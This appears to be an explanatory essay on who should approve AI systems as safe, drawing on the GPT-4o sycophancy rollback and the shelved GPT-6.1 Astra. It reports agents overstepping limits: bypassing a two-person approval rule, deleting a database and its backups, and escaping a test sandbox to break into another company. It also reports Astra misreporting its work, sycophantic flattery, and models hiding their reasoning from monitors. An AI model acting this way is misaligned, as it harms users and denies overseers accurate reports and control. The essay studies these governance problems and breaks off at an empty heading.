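# Who should give final approval for an AI system's safety: developers, deployers or operators

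## What a sign-off is, who could give it, and which failures users can see

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems read medical scans, steer cars, write software and answer questions from the public. Before such a system goes into use, somebody decides that it is safe enough, and somebody ought to keep reviewing that decision while the system is in use. A *sign-off* puts this decision on record. A named person or body states that the system may go into use or stay in use, and without that statement it may not. The signer could be the company that built the system, the hospital or bank that bought it, the people who work with it every day, or a public authority.

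Long before AI, engineers faced the same question for aircraft, nuclear plants and other machines whose failure can hurt people. They often answer it with a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*, by Ryan, Porter and colleagues, describes how manufacturers and operators claim that the system is acceptably safe, break that claim into smaller ones (such as that the software tests are complete) and attach evidence to each. A regulator or an independent assessor then reviews the whole case and may approve it. This process suits systems that learn from data badly, because engineers do not yet agree on good practice for building them and the assessor therefore has no settled standard for judging the evidence.

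### Four powers and two decisions

Calls to give clinicians, soldiers or outside experts "a say" over an AI system can refer to different powers. The power to *advise* is the right to give an opinion that the decision-maker may ignore. The power to *test* lets the holder try the system and report how it fails. A *red team*, a group whose job is to make a system fail before others do, has this power, but even a damning report from it may not affect what happens next. A *veto* is the power to stop a release or continued use. The power to *withdraw* is the practical ability to take a running system out of service, which the holder of a veto does not always have. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off for everyone at once, and a hospital can switch it off on its own wards, but a nurse can often do no more than disregard a warning on a screen.

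Whoever signs off must be able to refuse, because otherwise their approval decides nothing. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on where human judgement has to enter automated work, adds that they also need the evidence, the time and the powers to act. Even a formal veto can fail in practice. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses 695 publicly documented incidents with AI agents, systems that take actions on a user's behalf. One incident involved Amazon, which normally required two people to approve changes to its live systems. In December 2025 its coding agent Kiro, assigned to fix a bug, inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed the two-person rule and took a cloud service offline in mainland China for roughly 13 hours.

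Approving a release and approving continued use are separate decisions. The person who approves a release relies on test results and predictions, while the person who approves continued use can look at what the system has done. By then, the system may have changed. Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2023) point out in *What's my role?* that some systems keep adapting after release and that their surroundings keep changing.

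There is also a theoretical reason one approval cannot do both jobs. Li and colleagues prove that, for a broad enough class of systems, no algorithm can correctly decide in every case whether a system will keep to its goal forever. Such an algorithm could also solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given computer program ever stops, and Alan Turing showed that no machine can do this. The proof concerns the worst case, so an engineer may well be able to verify a particular simple system in advance.

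Their arithmetic on how often to check is of more practical use. Suppose an agent works in steps, and each step comes out right with probability at least $p$, given that all the steps before it did. A run of $L$ steps is then right throughout with probability at least $p^L$. If the overseer wants that guarantee to stay at or above some target $\tau$, the longest run between two checks is

$L^* = \lfloor \ln \tau / \ln p \rfloor$.

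With $p = 0.95$ and $\tau = 0.5$, Li and colleagues get 13 steps. With $p = 0.99$, the same formula gives 68. Because the result depends so heavily on $p$, somebody has to measure $p$ where the system will be used. An organisation that copies the developer's figure is guessing that it applies there. The alternative is *local validation*, in which the buyer tests the system on its own data and in its own setting before relying on it.

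### The candidates

The *developer* is the organisation that builds or trains the system; European Union law calls it the "provider". It knows the design, the training data and its own test results, and it decides what to release. It also earns money from releases and loses money from delays, and that pressure can affect its safety work. In 2018 a test car from Uber's self-driving unit killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Ryan and colleagues cite a later analysis of the crash that describes fears for the unit's survival and staff who felt unable to speak up about safety.

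The *deployer* is the organisation that uses the system in its own work or service, such as a hospital, bank or ministry. It knows its patients or customers, and it can pool the results of thousands of cases that no single employee sees together. A deployer that buys a finished product usually cannot inspect how the developer trained it. But it can often choose the set-up, which can determine whether the same model's failure on the same task is harmless or irreversible. Wang and colleagues conclude that what people can know, see, stop and undo when an agent fails depends critically on how much the agent does between the points at which a human is involved.

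*Operators* are the people who run the system or work alongside it day to day, such as clinicians, soldiers and safety drivers, though some laws and companies use the word for an organisation. They know how people actually do the work, and they are often the first to encounter a failure, if it is one they can notice. They seldom control anything beyond the case in front of them. Failures can also harm them severely. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, note that clinicians involved in an error that harmed a patient can suffer depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress, and that some have died by suicide, even where the organisation was responsible.

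Outside testers know how systems break, and some also know the field where the system will be used. They often depend on the developer for access, and they tend to have no control after they hand in their report. A public authority can forbid a system outright, which no single buyer can do, and it has no sales to lose, but it knows mainly what companies tell it. In the Tempe case, federal accident investigators criticised the national road-safety regulator for inadequate control over automated vehicles. The regulator had let companies decide whether to produce a safety assessment.

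The list of candidates leaves out people who are harmed by a system they neither built nor chose to use, such as the pedestrian in Tempe. Wang and colleagues describe a milder case, in which an agent testing a booking system removed a stranger from a waiting list and could not restore the place. Such people cannot advise, test, veto or withdraw, so they depend entirely on those who can.

### Failures that users notice, and failures that they do not

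Much of the case for letting users judge a system depends on their noticing when it fails. A *visible failure* is one the user notices at the time. An *invisible failure* is one the user does not notice or react to, though others may find it later or in pooled data.

In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson sorted goods by when a buyer learns their quality. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer) gives clothes as an example of a search good, which the buyer can inspect in the shop, and wine as an example of an experience good, whose quality the buyer learns by drinking it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after use. Car repair is the standard example. The driver can tell that the car runs again but not whether it needed a new engine or only an adjustment, and he may not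 even know whether the mechanic replaced the part on the bill.

Users can detect some errors in an AI system's output but not others. A programmer who runs faulty code will often learn of the fault within seconds. Li and colleagues use a bibliography reference to show why some errors leave no trace in the text. The entry looks the same whether or not the cited paper exists, so a reader can check it only by searching the literature. Detection also depends on the user's expertise. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) note in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* that a patient with medical training may be able to judge whether a treatment is necessary. By the same reasoning, a radiologist may catch a mistake in an AI reading of a scan, while the patient has to take the reading on trust.

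Buyers of credence goods cannot simply learn from experience, so they rely largely on institutions for protection. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, sellers have reason to be honest when three conditions hold: customers are alike; getting the diagnosis from one expert and the treatment from another would be wasteful; and either the customer can verify what the seller did or the law makes the seller liable for doing too little. Many countries also separate doctors from pharmacies, so that the person who prescribes a drug earns nothing from selling it. Applied to AI, this supports outside verification, liability, and testers with no stake in the sale. The analogy is imperfect because the economists mostly study experts who know the truth and may profit by hiding it, whereas a developer can be as ignorant of a model's fault as its customers are. Users may even like the fault, as they did with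 OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025. A hospital may have to test a model against its own records to find a fault, as with a sepsis warning model in the United States.

### How many failures draw a reaction

Potts and Sudhof (2026) tried to count these failures in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*. They used WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, whose users let researchers publish what they wrote in exchange for free access. They drew 100,000 conversations at random after excluding non-English conversations, immediate refusals, and adversarial or explicit material.

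To label the conversations, three AI models first tagged each one for signals such as "user corrects AI" or "user expresses frustration". Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then used a short report of those tags, without seeing the conversation itself, to decide whether there had been a failure and whether the user had reacted. On a trial sample of 10,000, it agreed with a second judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, in 94% of cases.

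Opus 4.6 found a failure in 62,557 of the 100,000 conversations. It classed 7,632 of these (12%) as visible, 49,368 (79%) as invisible and 5,557 (9%) as mixed, meaning the user caught some problems and missed others.

If the study's shares held, an approver who waited for complaints would miss most failures. If an assistant failed in 2% of conversations (a rate assumed for easy arithmetic), it would fail 200 times over 10,000 conversations. About 24 of those failures would be plainly visible, 18 mixed and 158 invisible. A company that counted only the plainly visible failures would put its failure rate at 0.24%, or at 0.42% if it also counted the mixed ones. An update that turned visible failures into invisible ones would look like an improvement.

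The 79% is probably too high as a measure of what users overlook. In 63% of the conversations, the user wrote only one message, so there was no later message in which to complain. Among conversations with more than one user message, the invisible share falls to 50%, which in the example above would leave 100 failures with some visible sign of trouble. More importantly, the label "invisible" means only that the user didn't overtly react, not that they didn't notice the failure or couldn't have noticed it. In the most common pattern, which Potts and Sudhof call the walkaway, the problem stays unsolved and the user stops writing. They suggest that failures drive people to leave abruptly, in which case many of these users had noticed the problem. The 79% is a much better measure of what a company would miss if it looked only for complaints.

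The conversations are also old, so Potts and Sudhof gave 2,000 of the single-message prompts to four newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and older GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and smaller Sonnet 4.6. The failure rate dropped from 41.7% for the original answers to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures again counted as invisible. The drop is believable, although Opus 4.6 was now grading its own answers and those of comparable models, without the lead in ability it had over the 2023 models. The invisible share in this re-test means almost nothing, because no user read the new answers and could have reacted to them.

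Differences between subjects fit the economists' distinction fairly well. Of the ten most common subjects, software development had the strongest association with visible failures, which Potts and Sudhof attribute to easily checked work and users with the expertise to check it. If that is right, the operators best placed to judge a system are those who can test its output quickly and independently as part of their work.

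Noticing a failure protects people only if someone who sees it can act in time. Wang and colleagues classed 152 of their 695 incidents as cases where nobody noticed the error before it affected later actions or other people. In another 60 incidents, people could see that something was wrong but had no real chance to stop it, and 54 of those involved agents that worked largely on their own. In one, a coding agent deleted a company's live database and its backups in roughly nine seconds. The incidents come from public repositories built on press reports, so the counts do not measure how common each kind is in everyday use.

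### A signature without control

A common answer to invisible failures is to have a professional confirm every output. Guidance from the National Health Service in England requires a healthcare professional to take the final decision. Lawton and colleagues, a group of doctors, lawyers and computer scientists, object that such a rule can shift blame to the clinician without also shifting control. They call the result a "liability sink", comparing the clinician to a heat sink, the piece of metal that draws unwanted heat out of a machine.

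Lawton and colleagues describe a system that recommends insulin for a diabetic patient. The doctor can accept the recommendation or replace it, but she may not know what data the developer used, or that the system is less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds. The recommendation also affects her judgement, since people tend to trust automated advice more than it deserves. If the patient comes to harm, the doctor is the easiest person to sue. Under English product liability law as it stood when they wrote, a patient suing the developer would have had to prove a defect in an opaque system, and software delivered without hardware did not even seem to count as a product. The hospital would normally pay for its employee's negligence, but only after a finding that the employee was at fault. The doctor could try to recover a share from the developer, but the developer may have excluded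 that in the contract.

Some clinicians seem to expect to be blamed when care involving an AI tool goes wrong. In *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, a British interview study, three of 20 professionals worried about their legal position if they went against an AI tool, and one family doctor would be comfortable only if the technology company took the liability. Two others thought the tools would help them document and defend their decisions. A psychiatrist in *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* assumed that a patient's suicide after bad AI advice would still be the psychiatrist's fault. These are expectations from small samples, and Lawton and colleagues offer a legal analysis with no count of judgments against clinicians, so how often clinicians are actually blamed remains an open question.

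The Tempe crash illustrates the argument. The car's software repeatedly changed its classification of a pedestrian with a bicycle, lost track of the pedestrian's path each time, and warned the safety driver late. Uber had not monitored whether its drivers stayed attentive, and its risk assessment was poor. Prosecutors said in 2019 that the company was not criminally liable; the driver was eventually convicted of endangerment. Ryan and colleagues hold her answerable for being distracted, but argue that other people's omissions had added to the risk she carried before she got into the car.

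The York researchers would still include operators in the decision. Lawton and colleagues would have the system show the likely results of each treatment and leave the choice to the doctor and patient. They think clinicians would accept liability for a decision they understood and controlled. Ryan and colleagues want the safety case to map who is responsible for what, from data collection to the final warning, so that an assessor can spot an overloaded operator before an accident happens.

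Another reason to doubt case-by-case confirmation as a safeguard comes from a pooled analysis of 106 experiments, cited by Li and colleagues. People working with AI did better than people alone, but on average worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, was better alone. A doctor who confirms a hundred recommendations also hasn't approved the system that made them, and quite possibly nobody asked her whether the hospital should have it. To sign off the system, she would need to see its results across many patients, have paid time to study them, and be able to have it switched off.

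## OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025: users liked the fault

In April 2025 OpenAI was both the developer and the deployer of GPT-4o, the default model in its chat assistant, ChatGPT. It could see how the model behaved across its users and could switch it off, which a doctor on a ward cannot do with an AI system. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short notice of 29 April.

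Four days before that notice, OpenAI had finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, back up their doubts and fuel their anger. Researchers call this fault *sycophancy*, meaning that the model agrees with people, praises them or validates them too much. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

### Four checks and a launch

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a longer post of 2 May, describes four kinds of pre-release check. Offline evaluations score the model on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, chat and personality. In expert testing, which staff call "vibe checks", experienced employees talk with the model at length and judge whether it behaves as the company wants. Safety evaluations, which can block a launch, mostly covered direct harm by malicious users and the model's answers on subjects such as suicide and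 health. If a candidate model still looks good, OpenAI gives it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions. The company tracks thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between side-by-side answers, and how much people use the product.

OpenAI also brings in red teams for its most advanced models and for risky new products. It expected this update to be fairly subtle, so outside testers may not have tested it before launch.

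The offline results were good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. The launch process did not test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while and the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, discourages it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the test results. It writes that "we decided to launch", does not name who approved the launch, and concedes that the decision was wrong.

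The New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It reports that engineers made many candidates and kept a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. One of these, which staff called HH, stood out in the A/B test because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. By then, the return rate had become an important measure for the product team. But Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team opened a chat channel to discuss sycophancy.

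In OpenAI's milder account, sycophancy was not an explicit finding of the hands-on testing, and some testers worried more about tone and style. If the employees are right, the testers had named the fault before launch and the company overrode a specific warning. It is hard to tell which account is closer to the truth, because some of the employees spoke anonymously and OpenAI had an interest in describing the warning as vague.

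OpenAI withdrew the update quickly. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. The company watched usage and feedback over the next two days and by Sunday had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

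The replacement had the same fault, apparently in a weaker form. Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify the replacement as GG, a version from late March. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, were too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because reverting to an earlier version would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

### How a thumbs-up can teach flattery

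In the later stages of training, GPT-4o writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and each has a weight. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

Suppose someone shows the model a weak business plan. On a scale from 0 to 1, the main signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering answer 0.7. Users' clicks give the frank answer 0.6 and the flattering one 0.8. (These numbers are invented.) If the clicks have weight $w$ and the main signal has the rest, the totals are

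$R_{\text{frank}} = 0.8(1-w) + 0.6w$

$R_{\text{flattering}} = 0.7(1-w) + 0.8w$

The frank answer scores higher than the flattering one as long as $w$ is below one third. Above that, the flattering answer scores higher, even if nobody at the company wants flattery. At $w = 0.2$ the frank answer scores 0.76 and the flattering one 0.72, while at $w = 0.5$ the scores are 0.70 and 0.75.

OpenAI's diagnosis is similar. In what it called an early assessment, the company said it believes that the changes in the update together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update also altered how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately.

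OpenAI had trained on users' preferences before. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a Wall Street Journal article that ziyunli excerpts online, describes a method that OpenAI staff called LUPO, or "local user preference optimization". ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their choices. Early versions that relied heavily on these choices did little better on internal tests of science or reasoning, but the model was very popular with users. Engineers kept using the method in later updates, although some staff warned that too much of it could make the model unsafe.

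The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem because it counted the same kind of click used in training. A company that trains a model to please users and then measures whether they are pleased will usually get a good result, whatever else the training has changed.

### One flattered user and many

People outside the test group began complaining about overdone praise the weekend after the release, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025). One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) mentions more worrying examples, in which ChatGPT supported outright delusions and destructive ideas.

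OpenAI's post doesn't give the size of the A/B group or its ratings, so one can only guess why the public found in two days what the test had missed. Someone who is told that his plan is brilliant has nothing to compare the answer with, and the plan may even be good. People can see the pattern when they post their answers side by side or give the model an idea they know is bad, but a count of clicks records neither. The critics may also have been different from most users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that the most vocal users hated HH, and many quieter ones may have gone on enjoying it.

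Many people, then, did not see the sycophancy in their own conversations until they saw it in other people's. Those it harmed most were probably the least likely to notice. In March, before HH, Altman and other leaders had received emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person had and was helping them understand the mysteries of the universe. The New York Times later found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT; nine of them were hospitalized and three died. Those conversations took place over many months and with other versions of the model, so they are weak evidence about one update that lasted a few days. They do show how little the company could see. Its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and did not yet search conversations for signs of distress.

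### An experiment on being agreed with

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, with 2,405 people in the United States, on whether people generally prefer a model that takes their side. The researchers first tested eleven leading models, including GPT-4o, on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged every poster in the sample to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

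In two of the experiments, 1,605 participants imagined that they were the person at fault in one of four such disputes. Each read a reply that either endorsed what they had done or agreed with the forum's verdict. In the third, 800 participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with a model the researchers had set up to be either sycophantic or not. Each participant saw only one kind of reply.

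People rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher for quality. In the live chats, they also said they were 13% more likely to return to the model with similar questions, and they trusted it 6% to 9% more. Participants who received sycophantic replies felt more in the right about the quarrel, by 62% and 43% in the imagined disputes and 25% in the live chats. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair things, by 28%, 21% and 10% respectively. When they wrote to the other person, half of them apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of those who had received non-sycophantic replies.

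Participants often described the sycophantic model as "objective" or "fair", so evidently many of them did not see its agreement as a fault. Telling people that a reply came from an AI rather than a human lowered their opinion of it but did not protect them from its influence.

The design has limits. The researchers compared sycophantic replies only with disapproving ones, because they found that people often read neutral replies as approval. In an earlier preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they deliberately asked for ambiguous, fairly low-stakes conflicts for the live chats. The researchers knew only one side of those conflicts, and some participants who came away feeling more in the right may well have been right. But the finding about preference doesn't depend on who was at fault, and even a small preference, if consistent, is enough to win an A/B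 test.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. The study checked 1.5 million conversations for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, and found severe cases in fewer than one in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. Most users never leave feedback, and the study rated the potential for harm, which is easier to identify from a transcript than actual harm.

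A good user rating is evidence that a model is sound only if users would have rated a faulty model lower. Users give lower ratings for slow answers and code that won't run, but they tend to rate a sycophantic model higher. An approver who sees user satisfaction jump after a change to the model's personality therefore has some reason to be more suspicious.

### A veto for uneasy testers

The programmer Willison (2025), who commented on OpenAI's post the day it came out, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks. It is easy to agree, because the testers knew the Model Spec well, were checking something no metric covered, and were right. Delaying a personality change by a week or two would also have inconvenienced users very little.

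But testers often feel uneasy about new software, and this case is famous because the unease turned out to be justified. OpenAI has not said how often its testers felt uneasy about updates that proved harmless. Suppose that 5 updates in 100 have a serious fault, and that testers object to four fifths of the faulty ones and one fifth of the sound ones. If testers had a veto, they would stop 23 updates, 19 of them sound. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so at these rates it would have lost roughly one a year. A company that ships changes every week would lose many more. How warm an assistant should be is also partly a matter of taste. Some people want a warm one, and it isn't obvious that a few employees should decide the limit.

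Testers also miss things. OpenAI says its experts try every new model before launch, yet GG reached the public in March with the same fault. Either the experts missed it or nobody acted on what they said.

Most of the worry about blocking good releases goes away if an objection only delays a release. The testers' flag would hold the release until somebody had measured the problem they suspected. This need not have taken long in April 2025. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, and OpenAI was already working on its own. OpenAI's staff could have given the old and new versions a few thousand posts like those Cheng and colleagues used, then counted how often each version sided with someone in the wrong. A large gap would have supported the testers' objection, and if there was none, the launch could have gone ahead a few days late.

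This works only for a fault that somebody can describe well enough to measure. When testers can't say what bothers them, a person still has to decide based on impressions. If waiting would do little harm, it seems reasonable to ask whoever wants to launch to justify doing so.

### What OpenAI promised, and what followed

In its notice of 29 April, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let more users test models before release. More user testing alone would have produced more of the kind of evidence that had just misled the company. OpenAI went further in a post on 2 May, saying it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat problems of behaviour, including personality, as grounds for blocking a launch. It would act on qualitative signals even when A/B results looked good. It also planned a trial phase for volunteers before some launches and promised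 to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations. Testers' opinions would count for more, but the company did not give testers a veto.

Later models seem to have improved. GPT-5, which became the default in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford and Common Sense Media compared it with GPT-4o that October. The director of the Stanford lab told the New York Times that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems but could not pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. In February 2026 GPT-4o still had the highest sycophancy score of any OpenAI model, according to Liberal.gr's *Η OpenAI αποσύρει το GPT-4o εν μέσω νομικών και κοινωνικών πιέσεων*, a Greek report based on a TechCrunch story.

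User preference continued to shape what OpenAI offered. OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o when it released GPT-5, but users revolted and it restored the old model for paying subscribers. *Amid Lawsuits, OpenAI Says It Will Retire “Reckless” Model Linked to Deaths* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that some users "preferred GPT‑4o’s conversational style and warmth". OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. It pointed to low use, but The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials had said in internal meetings that the model's potential for harm was difficult to contain. The same article quotes a man who says that GPT-4o talked him out of suicide, so not all the users who fought to keep it did so because it flattered them.

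Commercial pressure also continued. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

It is harder to tell whether OpenAI has kept its promise to block launches on qualitative signals. The clearest proof would be a launch that it stopped because testers objected, even though the metrics looked good. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, writing seven months after the promise, describe no such case, but a company has little reason to advertise one. A later security episode is not encouraging. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees warned executives about how the company was testing its models, and that the executives told them the tests had to move fast to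 meet release dates.

Better evidence may come from the courts or the states. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 a coalition of 42 state attorneys general served OpenAI with a subpoena for records on subjects including sycophancy and user retention. If those records become public, they may show how often a tester's objection has delayed a launch since May 2025.

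## GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026: the developer approves and outsiders assess

On 28 September 2026, the day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI said it had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had fallen short of the company's standards for safety and alignment. Alignment means, roughly, that a model does what the people responsible for it intend. OpenAI built Astra to carry out complex tasks with less human supervision and had planned to release it in October as part of ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* calls the decision a rare case of a major developer holding back a model on safety grounds.

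OpenAI's own tests had found Astra more deceptive than the previous model, and it did worse in two safety evaluations that the press reports do not identify. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Astra sometimes described its actions inaccurately and tended to go beyond its authorized task without checking back. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that it tried to use external tools even where this could create safety risks. Astra had improved in one respect, giving up less often when a task became hard. One guess is that the good and bad results may be connected, because an agent that keeps going when it is stuck has more chances to step outside its instructions.

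Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what work it had done. The reports don't specify the threshold. Astra's test results were bad, so nobody had to trust an impression over a metric. The episode therefore doesn't quite prove that OpenAI would act on testers' unease when the metrics are good, which it had not done with the GPT-4o update.

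### What a customer would have seen

Customers could not have found the fault before OpenAI did, because none of them had Astra. If OpenAI had released it, a programmer might have asked the agent to fix a bug and run all the tests, and the agent might have run half of them and reported that everything passed. Having delegated the job to save time, the programmer would mainly read the report. To catch the false statement, she would have to compare the report with the log line by line, which would take up much of the time she had saved.

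She would notice some of the other failures. If the agent deletes a folder she never mentioned, she will probably soon find that it is gone. But she can't tell from one bad run whether the new model is worse than the old one or she was unlucky.

A rough calculation shows how much evidence that comparison takes. Suppose the old model misreports its work in 1% of tasks and the new one in 3% (both rates are invented). A tester who accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference needs about

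$n = \dfrac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,0.01(0.99)+0.03(0.97)\,]}{(0.03-0.01)^2} \approx 764$

tasks for each version, and has to check every one of them against a record of what the model did. A developer can set up that many tasks, with known right answers, before release. A bank that runs thousands of agent tasks a week could do it too if it kept the logs, but by then the agent would already have been working on the bank's systems.

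The developer also has evidence that it rarely shares. It can read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before it acts, and it can test checkpoints, the copies saved at different points in training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model is easier to catch cheating if it writes down its plan to cheat. This advantage may be shrinking. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* relays an Axios report in which unnamed sources said that some advanced internal models had shown signs of hiding their reasoning or of giving misleading explanations that satisfied the people monitoring them. If so, the developer can't see some failures either.

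### Who recommends, who decides and who can overrule

The press accounts quote Jain on the reasons for shelving Astra, but they do not name the person or body that made the decision. The closest substitute for that information is OpenAI's written procedure.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers the most severe risks. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, recommends what safeguards a model needs. "OpenAI Leadership" can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* confirms that the leadership makes the final decision, and says the advisory group's advice can range from approving a deployment to asking for more tests or stronger protections.

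OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before deploying a model with "High" capability, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm. For a model with "Critical" capability, which could open up new routes to severe harm, it must also have them in place during development.

In September 2024, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* announced that the committee would become an independent oversight committee of the board, led by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. SD Times' *OpenAI announces changes to its safety and security practices* reports that the committee would have the power to delay a release until its safety concerns were addressed. On paper, the advisory group makes recommendations, the leadership decides, and the board committee has something close to a veto. Under the original 2023 framework, according to *OpenAI Revamps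 Safety Protocol*, the chief executive appointed the advisory group's members for one-year terms and could override them, and the board could overrule the chief executive.

The process OpenAI described on 18 November 2026 begins well before launch and has three stages. In the research stage, the company trains and tests a model in sandboxes, which are sealed computing environments without live internet access. Its employees then use the model for practical work, and finally the company makes it available to outsiders. A model needs a safety review before moving from one stage to the next. Sandboxing and monitoring matter most at the start, while the model's alignment and the controls built around it matter more once it has wider access.

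Earlier reviews make sense for agents, which can do harm before release. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Even a perfect approval process for public release would not have prevented that.

However, the November description is vaguer about who signs off. OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the board committee. Under the 2025 framework, the advisory group's recommendation was a regular step. "May" could mean that minor decisions skip the group, that the company has loosened the rule, or only that the wording is careless.

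OpenAI shelved Astra while it was rewriting its safety rules, and an outsider cannot check whether the decision followed either the old rules or the unfinished new ones. In May 2026 OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company was calling its safety rulebook outdated and rewriting it. On the day the Astra news came out, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, but treats full safety cases as an aspiration.

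### What other developers put in writing

OpenAI at least states who makes the final decision. Most of the twelve companies assessed in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) left it unclear who had the final decision or a veto, and used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for steps as serious as pausing development. The paper scored the companies' published safety policies, including those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and the median was 18%.

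The three companies differ most clearly on whether they have a dedicated executive risk officer, a senior manager whose job is to monitor risk rather than ship products. Anthropic scored 75% on this criterion and was the only company to describe a similar position in detail. Microsoft, Cohere and G42 each scored 25% for mentioning a related role without describing it. The other eight companies, including Google DeepMind, got no credit. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors.

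A risk officer does not necessarily have a veto. The scores also measure only written policies, and Stelling and colleagues warn that a company may do more or less than it has written down. They add that they checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. Anthropic has since rewritten its Responsible Scaling Policy, and version 3 took effect in February 2026, so the 75% score applies to older rules.

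Vague wording can also reduce a developer's legal risk. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own published framework. If the framework says only that the company "may" consult a committee, the company can hardly violate it by not doing so. This gives its lawyers a reason to prefer the vaguer wording, even though the law is meant to hold developers to their policies.

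### Assessors inside the building

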